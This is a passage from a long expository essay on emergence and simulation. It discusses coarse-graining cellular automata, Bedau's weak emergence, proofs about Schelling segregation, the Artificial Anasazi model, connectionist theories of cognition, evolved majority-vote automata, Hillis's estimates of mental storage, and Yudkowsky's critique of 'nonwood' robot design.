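Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if its left or right neighbour is the only black one. The result looks random. But three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. So if we divide the row into blocks of three, and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, a block will be black three steps later only if it and both its neighbouring blocks are black now. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256, in which every black region shrinks steadily from both ends.

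The summary is exact even though the details are very sensitive to the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) reports that a small change to the starting row of Rule 146 can produce differences that spread without limit. But if the change doesn't alter the summary of the starting row, it doesn't alter any later summary either.

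Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these summaries predict very little. Even the one for Rule 146 soon has little left to predict. In a random row, one block in eight is black, but three steps later only about one in 512 is. After that, the summary mostly predicts that there are no black blocks, while the underlying cells remain disordered. The simplest summary for Rule 110, which is a universal computer, relies on the fact that the rule never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white. The summary colours that block black and every other block white, so its prediction that everything will be white from then on is correct but not useful.

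Other summaries are more useful. Rule 184 is a crude model of single-lane traffic, in which each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the cell ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of two and replace the cars with three densities. The resulting summary tracks jams and stretches of empty road without tracking individual cars. They also studied a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik. After filling in the parts of its rule that the designers had left open, they found a summary that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else. So even a universal system can have a summary that captures something about its behaviour.

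The 16 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no summary are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. Rule 154 and its relatives belong to the class whose rows settle into repetition, so a rule that looks more orderly is not always easier to summarise. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed for lack of computing power. The number of ways to colour the blocks grows extremely fast, from about 65,000 for blocks of four to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, found a way to abandon most colourings early and searched up to blocks of seven on a laptop, looking for summaries that are themselves among the 256 rules. They found 56 new pairings of a rule with a summary, but none for the 16, and blocks of seven produced no pairings that blocks of five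 and six had not. Nobody knows how to prove that a rule has no summary at any block size, so the 16 rules may have summaries that are too large to find, or none at all.

### How good a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses these results in a general argument against Bedau. The argument is that irreducibility rules out prediction only if scientists demand a method that covers every case, works arbitrarily far into the future, or gets every detail right, and they never demand any of these.

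In one example, a population starts with one bacterium, and every bacterium divides in two in each of n rounds. A program that counts them by adding one for each bacterium present in each round needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions, while a program that doubles the total each round needs only n steps. The doubling program is faster as n grows, and definitions of irreducibility usually compare programs in this way. But if the doubling program does some unnecessary work in each round, it can be slower than the adding program until n reaches about 10. A theorem about large n therefore doesn't establish which program will finish first for a particular n.

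The precision required matters even more. Finding the shortest route through 100 towns could take longer than the age of the universe, yet people have fast methods that find good routes. Weather forecasters also score forecasts on a scale, rather than as successes or failures, and the score takes account of how confident the forecaster was. If two forecasters are both right on 60 per cent of days, one who claims to be 60 per cent sure scores better than one who claims to be 90 per cent sure.

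Bedau then has to decide how accurate a prediction made without running the system must be to stop a behaviour from counting as emergent. If it must be perfect, every natural process is emergent, because nobody predicts anything in nature perfectly. If a good prediction is enough, irreducibility no longer guarantees that any behaviour is emergent. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of the ball in a pinball machine. Irreducibility might prevent anyone from calculating the ball's position exactly, for every game and for all time, but it does not prevent someone in the future from getting very close.

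This argument is persuasive about pinball and weather, which people measure with error. It is weaker against Bedau's favourite example, the Game of Life, because Life's rule is exact. The question of when the R pentomino settles down is exact too, so it is reasonable to ask for the precise answer, 1,103 generations. Tabatabaei Ghomi also goes too far in saying that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of Rule 110 that discard only differences with no lasting effect, but the rules of these versions are as complicated as the original, so using them saves no effort.

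### What counts as running the system

Another difficulty is that Bedau's definition needs a clear boundary between simulation and every other way of working something out. The R pentomino is the standard example of something that only simulation can reveal, but working out what happens to it also takes reasoning. It lies on an endless board, and nobody updates all of it. People ignore the empty regions because they reason that a dead cell surrounded by dead cells will stay dead. The run also can't show that the growth has ended, since no run can cover all future ticks. To establish that it has ended at tick 1,103, someone has to give a small proof that the blocks stay still, the blinkers only alternate, and the departing gliders have nothing in their way.

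Bedau can answer that the proof would be useless without the run. His definition requires simulation to be necessary but allows other reasoning to help. That seems right, but HashLife can also find the R pentomino's fate, and it does so without computing the whole board at most of the ticks along the way. If HashLife is a simulation, then simulating does not require going through every step, and if it isn't, the R pentomino's fate is not weakly emergent.

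In nature the boundary is even less clear, because people choose the parts and the length of a step. A model of a stock market may treat investors as the parts, while a model of one investor may use neurons. The same outcome might need a long simulation under one choice and a line of algebra under another.

In 2008 the philosopher Paul Hovda proposed replacing the sharp boundary with degrees of emergence, measured by how much simulation a result requires. This handles mixed cases like the R pentomino well. But as Tabatabaei Ghomi reports, Hovda admitted that the amount depends on the formal language one uses and on how one counts the steps. For example, the trillionth tick of a glider gun takes a vast amount of simulation for a program that updates every cell, but very little for HashLife, which remembers squares it has seen. If the measure uses the best possible program, nobody knows how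 much simulation most patterns require.

Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, responds to the suspicion that emergence is about us and not the world. In weak emergence, many small causes interact in such a complicated way that an explanation has to follow them one by one, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web". Bedau argues that this web would exist even if nobody wanted to predict anything. The definition of weak emergence refers to what can be derived, but an indirect definition can still be accurate. For example, mathematicians define an irrational number as one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, but irrational numbers don't depend on mathematicians. Bedau calls Hovda's definition of degrees of emergence the most precise available but takes no stand on how to measure them.

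This argument supports the definition better than it supports the examples. In Rule 90, too, every cell depends on its neighbours at every step, and tracing the causes one by one would reveal as dense a web as in many irreducible rules. Yet Rule 90 has a shortcut because the influences happen to cancel, as algebra shows. Whether a web of causes has a shortcut may well be an objective fact, but its tangled appearance is not good evidence that it has none.

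### When a proof arrives forty years later

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how the evidence can change. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) placed 35 stars and 35 zeros along a line in random order, representing two groups of people. Everybody wanted at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on each side, to be like themselves. Anyone dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this condition. Schelling did this without a computer, and American Scientist's *The Math of Segregation* describes the first version as a paper-and-pencil exercise. In his experiments, people who would have accepted half ended up with about 80 per cent of their neighbours like themselves. According to *Emergence*, a preference for only 30 per cent similar neighbours is enough to produce segregation on a grid.

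Schelling deliberately left organised discrimination and income differences out of his model, and said that both might matter more than individual choice. He argued that one cannot infer people's wishes from the pattern they produce. Later researchers ran many versions of the model and mostly got the same result. A few proved that altered versions, in which people occasionally move somewhere they like less, eventually produce complete segregation.

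Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012), in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation*, gave the first proof for a version without such mistakes. They put n people in a ring and assign each to one of two groups by coin toss. Everyone looks at w neighbours on each side and wants at least half of them to be from their own group. At each step, two unhappy people from different groups, chosen at random, swap places. On a very large ring the swapping almost certainly stops eventually, and the average length of a single-group stretch is then at most a constant times w². This length does not grow with n, so small experiments with a few dozen people gave a misleading picture of how far segregation spreads.

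The proof depends on what Brandt and colleagues call a firewall, a stretch of w + 1 people from the same group. Each of them has at least w neighbours of their own kind among the 2w they look at, so they are all content and will never move, whatever happens around them. A stretch of one group cannot extend past the other group's firewall. The remaining step is to work out how far apart the firewalls are.

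A firewall can form where one group starts with a large enough majority, provided that the minority moves out before changes just outside wear the majority down. This resembles an election in which the winner stays ahead throughout the count. If the winner gets a votes and the loser b, and the votes are counted in random order, a theorem from 1887 gives the chance of that as

(a − b) / (a + b)

Here the lead is around √w out of roughly w votes, so the chance is about 1/√w at each end of the stretch and about 1/w for both ends together. Someone walking round the ring in blocks of 6w people therefore passes a number of blocks proportional to w, and so a number of people proportional to w², before meeting a firewall.

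Brandt and colleagues call the final state "nearly integrated", which is true relative to the whole ring but may not seem true to the people living there. When w is large, a stretch of w² people is much longer than a neighbourhood of 2w + 1, so the theorem allows many of them to have only neighbours of their own kind.

Even with the proof, finding out which group will occupy a particular house still requires simulating the swaps. But Schelling wanted to know what usually happens, and for that the theorem is more useful than any number of runs, because it covers rings of every sufficiently large size and shows what limits the stretches. Before 2012, a person could easily have said that running the model was the only way to find out.

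Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2013) later proved results that few people would have guessed. In *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation*, they varied the share of like neighbours that people demand, counting each person as part of their own neighbourhood. If the share is below about 35.3 per cent, hardly anybody moves. Between that figure and 50 per cent, the stretches grow exponentially with w, which for large neighbourhoods makes them far longer than the w² limit at exactly 50 per cent. So people who ask for 40 per cent end up more segregated than people who ask for half. Fewer of them are unhappy at the start, so firewalls begin in fewer places and each spreads further before it meets another. Above 50 per cent, the two groups separate completely.

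*Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for the grid, which is closer to a real city. When people demand that slightly less than half of their neighbours belong to their own group, the single-group regions grow exponentially with the area of a neighbourhood.

A proof can also show which simulations are unnecessary. On a grid where each person has at most eight neighbours, the share of like neighbours can only be a fraction such as 1/3 or 3/8. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) gives a short proof that, with the same starting grid and the same random choices, all demands between two adjacent fractions lead to the same history. Demands for 34 and 37 per cent, for example, produce the same moves. There are only 22 such gaps between 0 and 1,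 so a modeller needs only 22 runs to test every possible demand on one starting grid.

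## Whether reproducing a behaviour explains it

When a simulation reproduces a behaviour, the modeller learns that the simulation's rules are enough to produce it. The real system may follow different rules. The modeller also may not know why the simulation's rules produce the behaviour, even after writing every line of the program.

Flocking shows that we can completely understand a model that reproduces a behaviour and still be wrong about the real animals. Reynolds's three rules make simulated birds, called boids, flock, and it is fairly easy to see why. But a boid reacts to every other boid within a certain distance, and real birds may not. Ballerini and colleagues photographed starlings over Rome and reported in 2008 that each bird keeps track of its nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away they are. The difference matters when a falcon attacks and the flock spreads out, because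 birds that reacted only within a fixed distance would lose touch with each other.

### Growing the history of a valley

Most models of this kind are built to reproduce a general pattern, such as segregation or a traffic jam. Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002), in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, tried to reproduce one particular history. Their model, usually called Artificial Anasazi, covers Long House Valley, an area of 96 square kilometres in northeastern Arizona. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of today's Pueblo peoples, grew maize there until they left around 1300. Archaeologists have surveyed the valley's settlements and estimated how many households lived there over the centuries. The team used tree rings, pollen and sediments to work out how much maize each hectare could have produced each year.

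The program puts simulated households on this landscape in the year 800 and runs until 1350. Each household has five people, who each eat 160 kilograms of maize a year, and can store two years' supply. If its stored grain and expected harvest won't last through the coming year, the household takes the nearest empty plot likely to yield enough, or leaves the valley if there is none. When daughters grow up, they may start households of their own.

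An earlier version of the model got the rises and falls roughly right but had far too many people, and every change that lowered the population made it collapse too soon. Axtell and colleagues then let households differ in how long they lasted, how long they stayed fertile and how readily they split. This gave them six parameters to adjust, plus two for the average harvest and its variability. They searched for the combination of values that best matched the archaeological record.

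The best runs follow the record well. The simulated population rises and falls at about the right times, though it is a little low for the first 200 years and a little high at its peak just after 1100. It also clusters along the borders between farming zones and drifts northwards, as the real one did. The main failure comes at the end, when the real valley emptied but the simulated one still had enough good land for a smaller population in the north. Axtell and colleagues infer from this that the environment alone probably did not drive everyone out, and that some people who could have stayed left for social reasons, though they also mention disease as a possibility.

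They conclude that their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history", because in their view explaining a history means specifying agents that generate it. Epstein's motto made growing a pattern only necessary for explaining it, but they treat it as sufficient.

Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, denies that reproducing a behaviour is enough to explain it, and compares the Anasazi model with a simulated car crash. Crash software divides a car into small cells, uses measured properties for each one, and applies well-established laws of mechanics. An engineer can then trace how the force of the impact reached the windscreen and broke it. The rules for Anasazi households have no comparable support. Nobody can observe or experiment on the Anasazi, and small farming societies today differ widely in how much people share and cooperate, which probably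 matters most when food is short. The model also applies the same rules to settlers in an empty valley and to families whose community is collapsing.

Grüne-Yanoff does not think the good fit makes up for this, since indefinitely many other rules would fit about as well. Narrowing the possible histories down to two or three would be real progress, but with thousands of candidates, nearly all the work of finding the actual history remains. Grüne-Yanoff therefore calls the ability of such models to generate so much "not an asset, but an embarrassment".

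Part of the evidence for this objection is mistaken. Grüne-Yanoff writes that Axtell and colleagues got similar results with individuals in place of households, but Axtell and colleagues had only suggested trying it. The results they did report support the objection better. They measured the gap between simulation and record in three ways, and the best upper limit on a household's lifespan was 32, 39 or 34 years depending on the measure, so the record does not determine even this one number very closely.

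Grüne-Yanoff does allow that a simulation can identify a function that something in the real system must perform. An early model of the atmosphere, for example, used only well-accepted physical laws. It reproduced the world's winds for about four weeks before its results became chaotic. The modellers fixed this by assuming that the air never loses kinetic energy, although friction actually turns some of it into heat. The improved model was wrong about what keeps the real atmosphere stable, but it showed that the first version lacked something to damp disturbances. On this view, the Anasazi model lacks something that would empty the valley. A rule that departing families lead others to leave would fill the gap, but it would explain little because it comes close to assuming the exodus.

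Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and compared it with a much simpler one, which assumes that the valley always held exactly as many households as it could feed, whatever rules they followed. This carrying capacity is the number of plots that yield enough for one household. Janssen found that the original model's success depends on two parameters that adjust the carrying capacity, and that the households' behaviour improves the fit only modestly.

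The two parameters are the average harvest and its variability, and the settings Janssen lists show why they matter so much. In an ordinary year, a hectare in the northern part of the valley yields 821 kilograms before any adjustment, just above the 800 a household needs. The best fit multiplies every harvest by 0.56, which leaves 460 kilograms, so a plot must be at least 1.74 times as good as the average to feed a household. If soil quality follows a bell curve with the default standard deviation of 0.1, practically no plot is that good. With the fitted value of 0.4, about 3 plots in 100 are. In the wettest years, when the same land yields 1,153 kilograms before adjustment, more than a quarter of the plots are good enough. The two parameters therefore largely determine how many households the valley can hold, and the climate record determines when that number rises and falls.

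Given this result, the population record is reasonable evidence that harvests limited the population, but very weak evidence about how families chose their fields. Counting good plots is far simpler than following every family for 550 years, and it matches the record almost as well. It can also be used to answer what-if questions, such as how a wetter century would have affected the population. Janssen fitted both numbers to the population record, so getting the average size right is not much of a success, but the timing of the rises and falls comes from the climate data.

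Modellers have begun to take the distinction more seriously. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) proposes a scale for how plausible a simulation is as an explanation, and uses the Anasazi model as an example. Reproducing the target pattern gets a model only to Level 1, a "phenomenal model". The example credits the simulation with reproducing the abandonment of the valley, although Axtell and colleagues said it did not fully do so. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* treats it as an advantage that the model is only one candidate, and studies how households might have chosen their farmland. Janssen's result suggests that household numbers alone will not be enough to choose between such rules, because the rules affect them so little. Evidence of where people lived may be more useful.

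### Whether a network is a theory

The Anasazi modellers knew the rules their model followed because they had written them. In the 1980s, psychologists known as connectionists began to use neural networks to reproduce human abilities such as reading aloud. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right answers. Connectionists choose the layout, the training method and the examples, but they do not write the rules for doing the task, and they may not know how the trained network does it.

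McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories. Someone who writes a traditional simulation usually starts with a theory and uses the program to work out what follows from it. A connectionist may have only the trained network, and so no theory to compare with a rival's. McCloskey thought networks could still help people develop theories, and suggested treating them rather like laboratory animals. Studying rats can help researchers develop a theory of human memory, although the rats themselves are not a theory.

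In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green imagines a historian who trains a network to simulate revolutions. The network takes in facts about the economy, public morale and popular ideas, passes them through 72 units in the middle, and correctly predicts whether a revolution, a compromise or a crackdown will follow. The historian still can't say what any of the 72 units stands for, or why there should be 72 rather than 70. Green concludes that the historian has learned very little about revolutions. This may be too harsh by Hempel's standard, since correct predictions are valuable, but the historian could not tell a government what to change.

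Seidenberg (1993) replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* that connectionism offers a small set of general principles that apply in many areas, and that theories built from them can explain behaviour and not merely describe it. *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (Goldsmith, 1998) describes how this works for a model of reading that Seidenberg built with James McClelland. Many psychologists had assumed that readers use two processes, one that applies spelling rules to words like "mint" and one that looks up exceptions like "pint". The network handles both kinds of word, and invented words too, with a single set of connections and no stored list of words.

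People take longer to read exceptions than regular words, mainly when the exceptions are rare. The model links these two facts because every word changes the same connections in the network. "Mint", "hint" and "print" all strengthen the short "i", which interferes with reading "pint". A common exception such as "have" gets so much practice that "gave" and "save" hardly interfere with it, but a rare exception gets too little. This explanation takes a few sentences, and experimenters can test it on words the network has never seen, so it meets McCloskey's demand for a theory. But Seidenberg and McClelland had to work it out and state it, and their network would have read just as well if they had not. As Goldsmith points out, scientists put forward theories, and models only help them do it.

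Goldsmith's best example concerns deep dyslexia, a disorder that can follow brain damage. People with it sometimes misread a word as one that looks similar or one with a related meaning. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a network that had learned to map spellings to meanings, and it made both kinds of error. David Plaut and Shallice then rebuilt the network with different layouts, training methods and ways of judging its answers, but the mixture of errors hardly changed. In every version, activity settled into stable patterns, one for each familiar meaning, as a ball rolls to the bottom of the nearest dip. Damage shifts the edges of the dips, so a word that starts near an edge can end up in the wrong one.

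Plaut and Shallice's work also answers Green's complaint that a network with 326 units would probably do as well with 325, so its success confirms nothing about any particular unit. They changed the details of the network and found that the errors stayed the same. This showed them which features didn't matter and left them with one that probably did.

### A baby's mistake and a forecast

In 2010 the two sides of a similar dispute published companion articles. In *Letting structure emerge*, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues argued that human thought and language emerge from large numbers of simple processes that are not themselves thoughts. They regarded concepts, rules and hypotheses as rough descriptions of the outcome, sometimes useful and often misleading.

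One of their examples is a mistake that babies of eight to ten months make. An experimenter hides a toy under a lid at place A several times, and each time the baby finds it. Then, while the baby watches, the experimenter hides it at place B. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A. The psychologist Jean Piaget took this as a sign that babies do not yet believe objects exist independently of their own actions.

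The emergentist model has only a level of activity for each direction in which the baby might reach, and no beliefs about objects. Seeing the toy hidden at B raises the activity for B. During the delay this fades, while the memory of earlier reaches raises the activity for A, and the baby reaches in the direction with more activity. If this is right, a shorter delay or fewer earlier trials at A should make the mistake less common, and experiments confirmed that such changes affect it. The mistake should also be possible without any toy, and babies do reach back to A when there is only a lid to reach for. Finally, the memory should be of a particular movement. When experimenters changed the baby's posture before the trial at B, so that reaching for A would need a different movement, the mistake disappeared.

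These experiments strongly support the model, and they meet Woodward's standard because they show what happens to the mistake when one thing changes. Piaget's explanation gives no obvious reason why posture should matter. But the model is simple enough that its modellers could easily see why it did what it did, so its success gives little reassurance about larger networks.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, prefer to start from the problem the mind has to solve. They work out how an ideal reasoner would solve it with probability theory, and look for the mechanism later. For example, people who learn that horses, cows and dolphins share a property have to judge whether all mammals have it. An ideal reasoner whose knowledge of animals is organised as a family tree closely matches people's judgements, and does so better than one that uses a two-dimensional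 map. For judgements about cities, the map gives the better match. Comparing the models lets a researcher see exactly which assumption makes the difference.

Griffiths and colleagues warned that someone working from the bottom up might build a system that solves a cognitive problem and still not know "how or why it solves it successfully". Hillis made the same complaint, but they added that small differences in how neurons adjust or connect might lead to very different behaviour in a large network. Connectionist units are far simpler than real neurons, so a network might produce the right behaviour for reasons that don't apply to any brain.

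McClelland and colleagues replied that starting from the problem goes wrong if one has misunderstood the problem. A family tree, for instance, cannot easily represent what predatory birds, fish and mammals have in common. They also thought that ideal reasoners were too flexible, because almost any behaviour looks rational under some choice of problem and assumptions. Their own network for facts about living things learns gradually. It separates animals from plants before it separates one animal from another, and if it has been trained on more dogs than other animals, it mislabels a goat as a dog for a while. A theory of ideal reasoning would not predict this error by itself. Both criticisms have some merit, and Griffiths and colleagues accepted that a full account would eventually have to include mechanisms.

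Griffiths and colleagues also expected working down from probabilistic models to bring faster progress than studying what might emerge in connectionist networks. They argued that structured statistical models came closest to matching people in language, vision and reasoning. Within a few years, large neural networks had overtaken structured models in language and vision, and today's language models are networks of this kind. Griffiths and colleagues thought that a connectionist model could not easily reorganise what it knew when told that dolphins are mammals, but a language model can use such a correction at once, at least for the rest of the conversation.

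The warning has held up much better than the forecast. Engineers built networks that converse and write programs without knowing how the networks do it, and researchers have since had to reverse-engineer them to explain even small abilities such as adding two numbers. Part of the forecast was about understanding people, and the success of later networks is weaker evidence against that part. Language models learn from far more words than a child ever hears, so they may learn quite differently from a child.

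### Experiments on a simulation

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock argued in *Simulation Models as Opaque Thought Experiments* (2000) that a simulation resembles a thought experiment because it only draws out what its assumptions imply and cannot supply new facts about the world. In one thought experiment, Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair is heavier than either stone and should fall faster still. Anyone who follows the argument sees why the assumption fails. A simulation is more opaque, because people see the result without seeing how it follows from the assumptions.

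They therefore recommended investigating the simulation itself. Researchers should first explore it and decide what is worth measuring, then form hypotheses about why it behaves as it does and run experiments on it that could prove those hypotheses wrong. They should use the simulation to draw conclusions about nature only after they can explain it in this way. Bedau and Seymour did something like this when they scrambled the genes of their simulated creatures.

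Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and Rajarshi Das provided a particularly complete example in the 1990s, which they reviewed in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms* (1996). They wanted a cellular automaton that could determine which of two colours was in the majority. The automaton is a ring of 149 cells, each black or white. If most cells start black, the whole ring should turn black, and if most start white, it should turn white. A program that could count all the cells would do this easily, but each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of the three neighbours on either side.

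The obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority colour of the seven cells in its neighbourhood, almost never works. Black and white stretches form and then freeze, because the neighbourhood of a cell at the end of a stretch contains four cells of its own colour and three of the other.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, far too many to test one by one, so the team used a program to evolve them. It started with 100 random rules and tested each on 100 starting rows. It kept the best 20, made 80 new rules by combining parts of these and adding a few random changes, and repeated this for 100 generations. Most runs produced a crude strategy, such as turning the whole ring white unless it contained a long enough run of black cells, in which case black spread over the whole ring. A few runs found a much better rule. The table gives the share of correct answers on 10,000 random rows, most of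 which were hard because the two colours were nearly equal in number.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the local majority | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spread from long black runs | 65.2% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Best evolved rule | 76.9% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Rule designed by hand | 81.6% | 76.6% | 75.7% |

Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had designed the last rule in 1978 for a different purpose. In 1995, Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no two-colour rule of this general type can score perfectly on rings of every size.

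The crude strategy does hardly better than guessing on large rings because a large ring nearly always contains a long black run, whichever colour is in the majority. The best evolved rule does much better, but reading its 128 entries does not reveal why, so Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das did not yet have an explanation of how it worked.

When they drew the rows one below another, they saw that the cells soon formed large regions that were all black, all white, or a checkerboard. They then erased every cell that fitted one of these patterns, leaving only the boundaries between regions. The boundaries moved at fixed speeds and, when two met, either cancelled out or turned into a different boundary. The team called these boundaries particles and catalogued their speeds and collisions.

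With this catalogue, a reader can work out the result on paper. One example is a ring with a block of 60 black cells and a block of 89 white ones. The blocks meet at two boundaries, one of which stays still while the other opens into a checkerboard region. This region grows by one cell per step in each direction, replacing black cells on one side and white cells on the other. After 60 steps it has replaced all the black cells, and its edge hits the stationary boundary. The collision replaces both with a new boundary between checkerboard and white, which travels back across the checkerboard at three cells per step. The checkerboard's other edge is still moving ahead of it at one cell per step, so the new boundary gains two cells on it each step. The checkerboard is 120 cells wide at the collision, so it disappears after another 60 steps, leaving the whole ring white.

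With 89 black cells and 60 white ones, the checkerboard would have used up the white block first, and everything would have turned black. The rule in effect compares the lengths of the two blocks, because the checkerboard crosses both at the same speed and finishes the shorter one first. No cell counts anything. Nobody on the team had thought of this method before the program found it, though the rule designed by hand works in a similar way.

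The explanation also suggests where mistakes come from. In the first few steps from a random row, cells form small blocks of whichever colour is more common nearby, which loses some information about the exact totals. If the two colours are nearly equal in number, the blocks can favour the wrong one, and the particles will then give the wrong answer even though they compare the blocks correctly.

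Wim Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell tested the account in 1998. They built a second model that kept the particles, with their speeds and collisions, and left out the individual cells. Its predictions came close to the real scores for this rule and several other evolved rules. The model should have predicted this rule's score badly if the particles were only a by-product of how the rule worked.

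## Whether the idea of emergence can guide a builder

Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das found out how their best rule worked only after a program had evolved it, but someone who wants to build a thinking machine needs help earlier. Hillis complained in 1988 that the idea of emergence gives a builder no guidance, and he used much of the same essay to ask what a builder would need to know. He started with how much information a mind stores and how quickly the mind has to retrieve it, two quantities that experiments might determine.

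### A billion bits

Hillis cites an estimate that the brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses. This helps set an upper limit on its storage, since much of that capacity may go unused. The game of twenty questions suggests a lower limit. Skilled players need nearly all twenty yes-or-no answers to identify an object, so two players must both know the same 2²⁰ or so objects, about a million. These limits are too far apart to help a builder, so Hillis looked at how fast people learn.

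People memorising random syllables manage at most about one "chunk" a second, and a chunk holds less than 100 bits. Someone who learned at 100 bits a second for 16 hours a day, and never forgot anything, would know this much at the age of twenty:

20 × 365 days × 57,600 seconds × 100 bits ≈ 42 billion bits

Real learning seems to be far slower. In tests of exceptional visual memory, people get about five minutes to memorise a square of 100 by 100 random dots. They can probably pass by remembering a few hundred bits, which is about one bit a second. Hillis knew of no evidence that anyone could commit more than a few bits a second to long-term memory. He estimated the total at a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred, which works out to 2.4 bits a second. That estimate would be much too low if the brain stored everything the eyes send it, but he saw no evidence that it does.

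To estimate the rate of memory access that thinking requires, Hillis guessed that a practical memory would be about 10 per cent efficient, so a billion bits of knowledge would take up ten billion bits of memory. He also guessed that thinking means going through a large part of that memory several times a second, which requires about 10¹¹ bits a second. An ordinary computer of the time managed between 10⁶ and 10⁸. The Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 processors that Hillis had designed, managed about 10¹¹, and he admitted that the match was not entirely a coincidence.

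Language models now allow a rough check on the storage figure. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of bits, which a model can reproduce only by memorising them. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. If the same figure applies to it, it can store about 3.6 trillion bits, 36 times the top of Hillis's range, but it learned from far more text than anybody could read. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from the same year, has about 8 billion parameters and would store about 29 billion bits, which is within the range. It can hold a conversation and write short programs.

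So the estimate was a good one for 1988, as far as anyone can judge from such different systems. But it didn't help anyone build a mind, because builders who knew roughly how big the memory should be still had no idea what to put in it. Hillis pointed out that computers could already store a billion bits, which is 125 megabytes.

Hillis thought the main question was how much a builder would have to understand, and he suspected that a little might be enough. His example was a simulation of flowing liquid, in which identical particles move at one speed along the lines of a hexagonal grid and bounce off each other like billiard balls. Real molecules don't move this way, yet the model produces whirlpools and turbulence, because its collisions conserve energy and the number of particles. Hillis added that the physicists who made the model knew a lot about fluids, and so knew which features to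 keep. The shape of the grid mattered, for example, because the fluid in an earlier model with a square grid flowed differently in different directions.

### Wagons made of nonwood

Some builders took the idea of emergence as design advice and concluded that a machine should have no central control. Yudkowsky criticised them in *Selling Nonapples* (2008). The essay is mainly about Rodney Brooks, who built robots out of many small modules, each reacting to signals as they arrived. When an insect-like robot of this type hits an obstacle with its leg, it lifts the leg higher, without a map of the obstacle or a plan for getting round it. In Brooks's view, intelligence emerges from the interaction between the robot and its surroundings.

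Yudkowsky compares this to a man whose wooden wagons keep catching fire, and who announces that he will build them out of "nonwood" instead. Choosing wood narrows the choice of materials, but "nonwood" covers iron, water and everything else. Similarly, central control is one method of stopping a robot's parts from interfering with each other. A programmer who rejects it still needs some method, and has a much larger set of possibilities to search. Each module the programmer adds has to work with all the existing ones. Yudkowsky concludes that designs like this are "just protests" rather than choices.

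His contrasting case is Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that won a 212-kilometre desert race for driverless cars in 2005. Thrun had earlier extended the programming language C++ so that a variable could hold a probability distribution instead of a single value, which made it easier to combine readings from several unreliable sensors. Programmers could also leave gaps in their code for the computer to fill in by training on examples. Thrun used this language to write a 137-line program for a robot that delivered mail along corridors, and the robot needed less than two hours of training. He estimated that comparable systems usually took at least a hundred times as much code.

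This striking number doesn't come from a controlled comparison. The 137 lines exclude the code that implements the language, and nobody tested Brooks's methods in the same corridors with the same mail. One reader found no sign that the car that won the race had used Thrun's language.

Other readers doubted Yudkowsky's account of Brooks. One had asked a robotics researcher who ran a champion robot football team. The researcher said that people liked Brooks's approach because it worked very well and was the simplest way to program many things, and that all the top teams used it, as far as the researcher knew. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't match what he had found, and that he would treat his own claim as uncertain until he saw more evidence. Another reader argued that the approach had to be a real design because people had built real robots with it. Yudkowsky answered that almost any idea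 in AI works on a few examples.

The readers seem to be right about Brooks. His subsumption architecture is built in layers, and a higher layer, such as one for exploring, can take over from a lower one, such as one for avoiding walls. The programmer gets each layer working in the real world before adding the next. This gives a builder much more practical guidance than "no central control". Yudkowsky's criticism applies better to people who kept that slogan without the layers.

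A reader called Yvain also objected that "not X" can be very useful advice when X is an attractive mistake. If people keep trying to sell apples in a town that doesn't want any, telling them to stop may be most of the help they need. Yudkowsky called this a fair point. It is probably the best case for emergence as a guide, because someone who believes that thought emerges from simpler processes will at least not try to program every thought by hand. But that belief gives a builder little guidance beyond this. A commenter pointed out that ants follow a great many simple rules, which evolution took millions of years to fit together, so a programmer who writes ten simple rules has not done the same thing.

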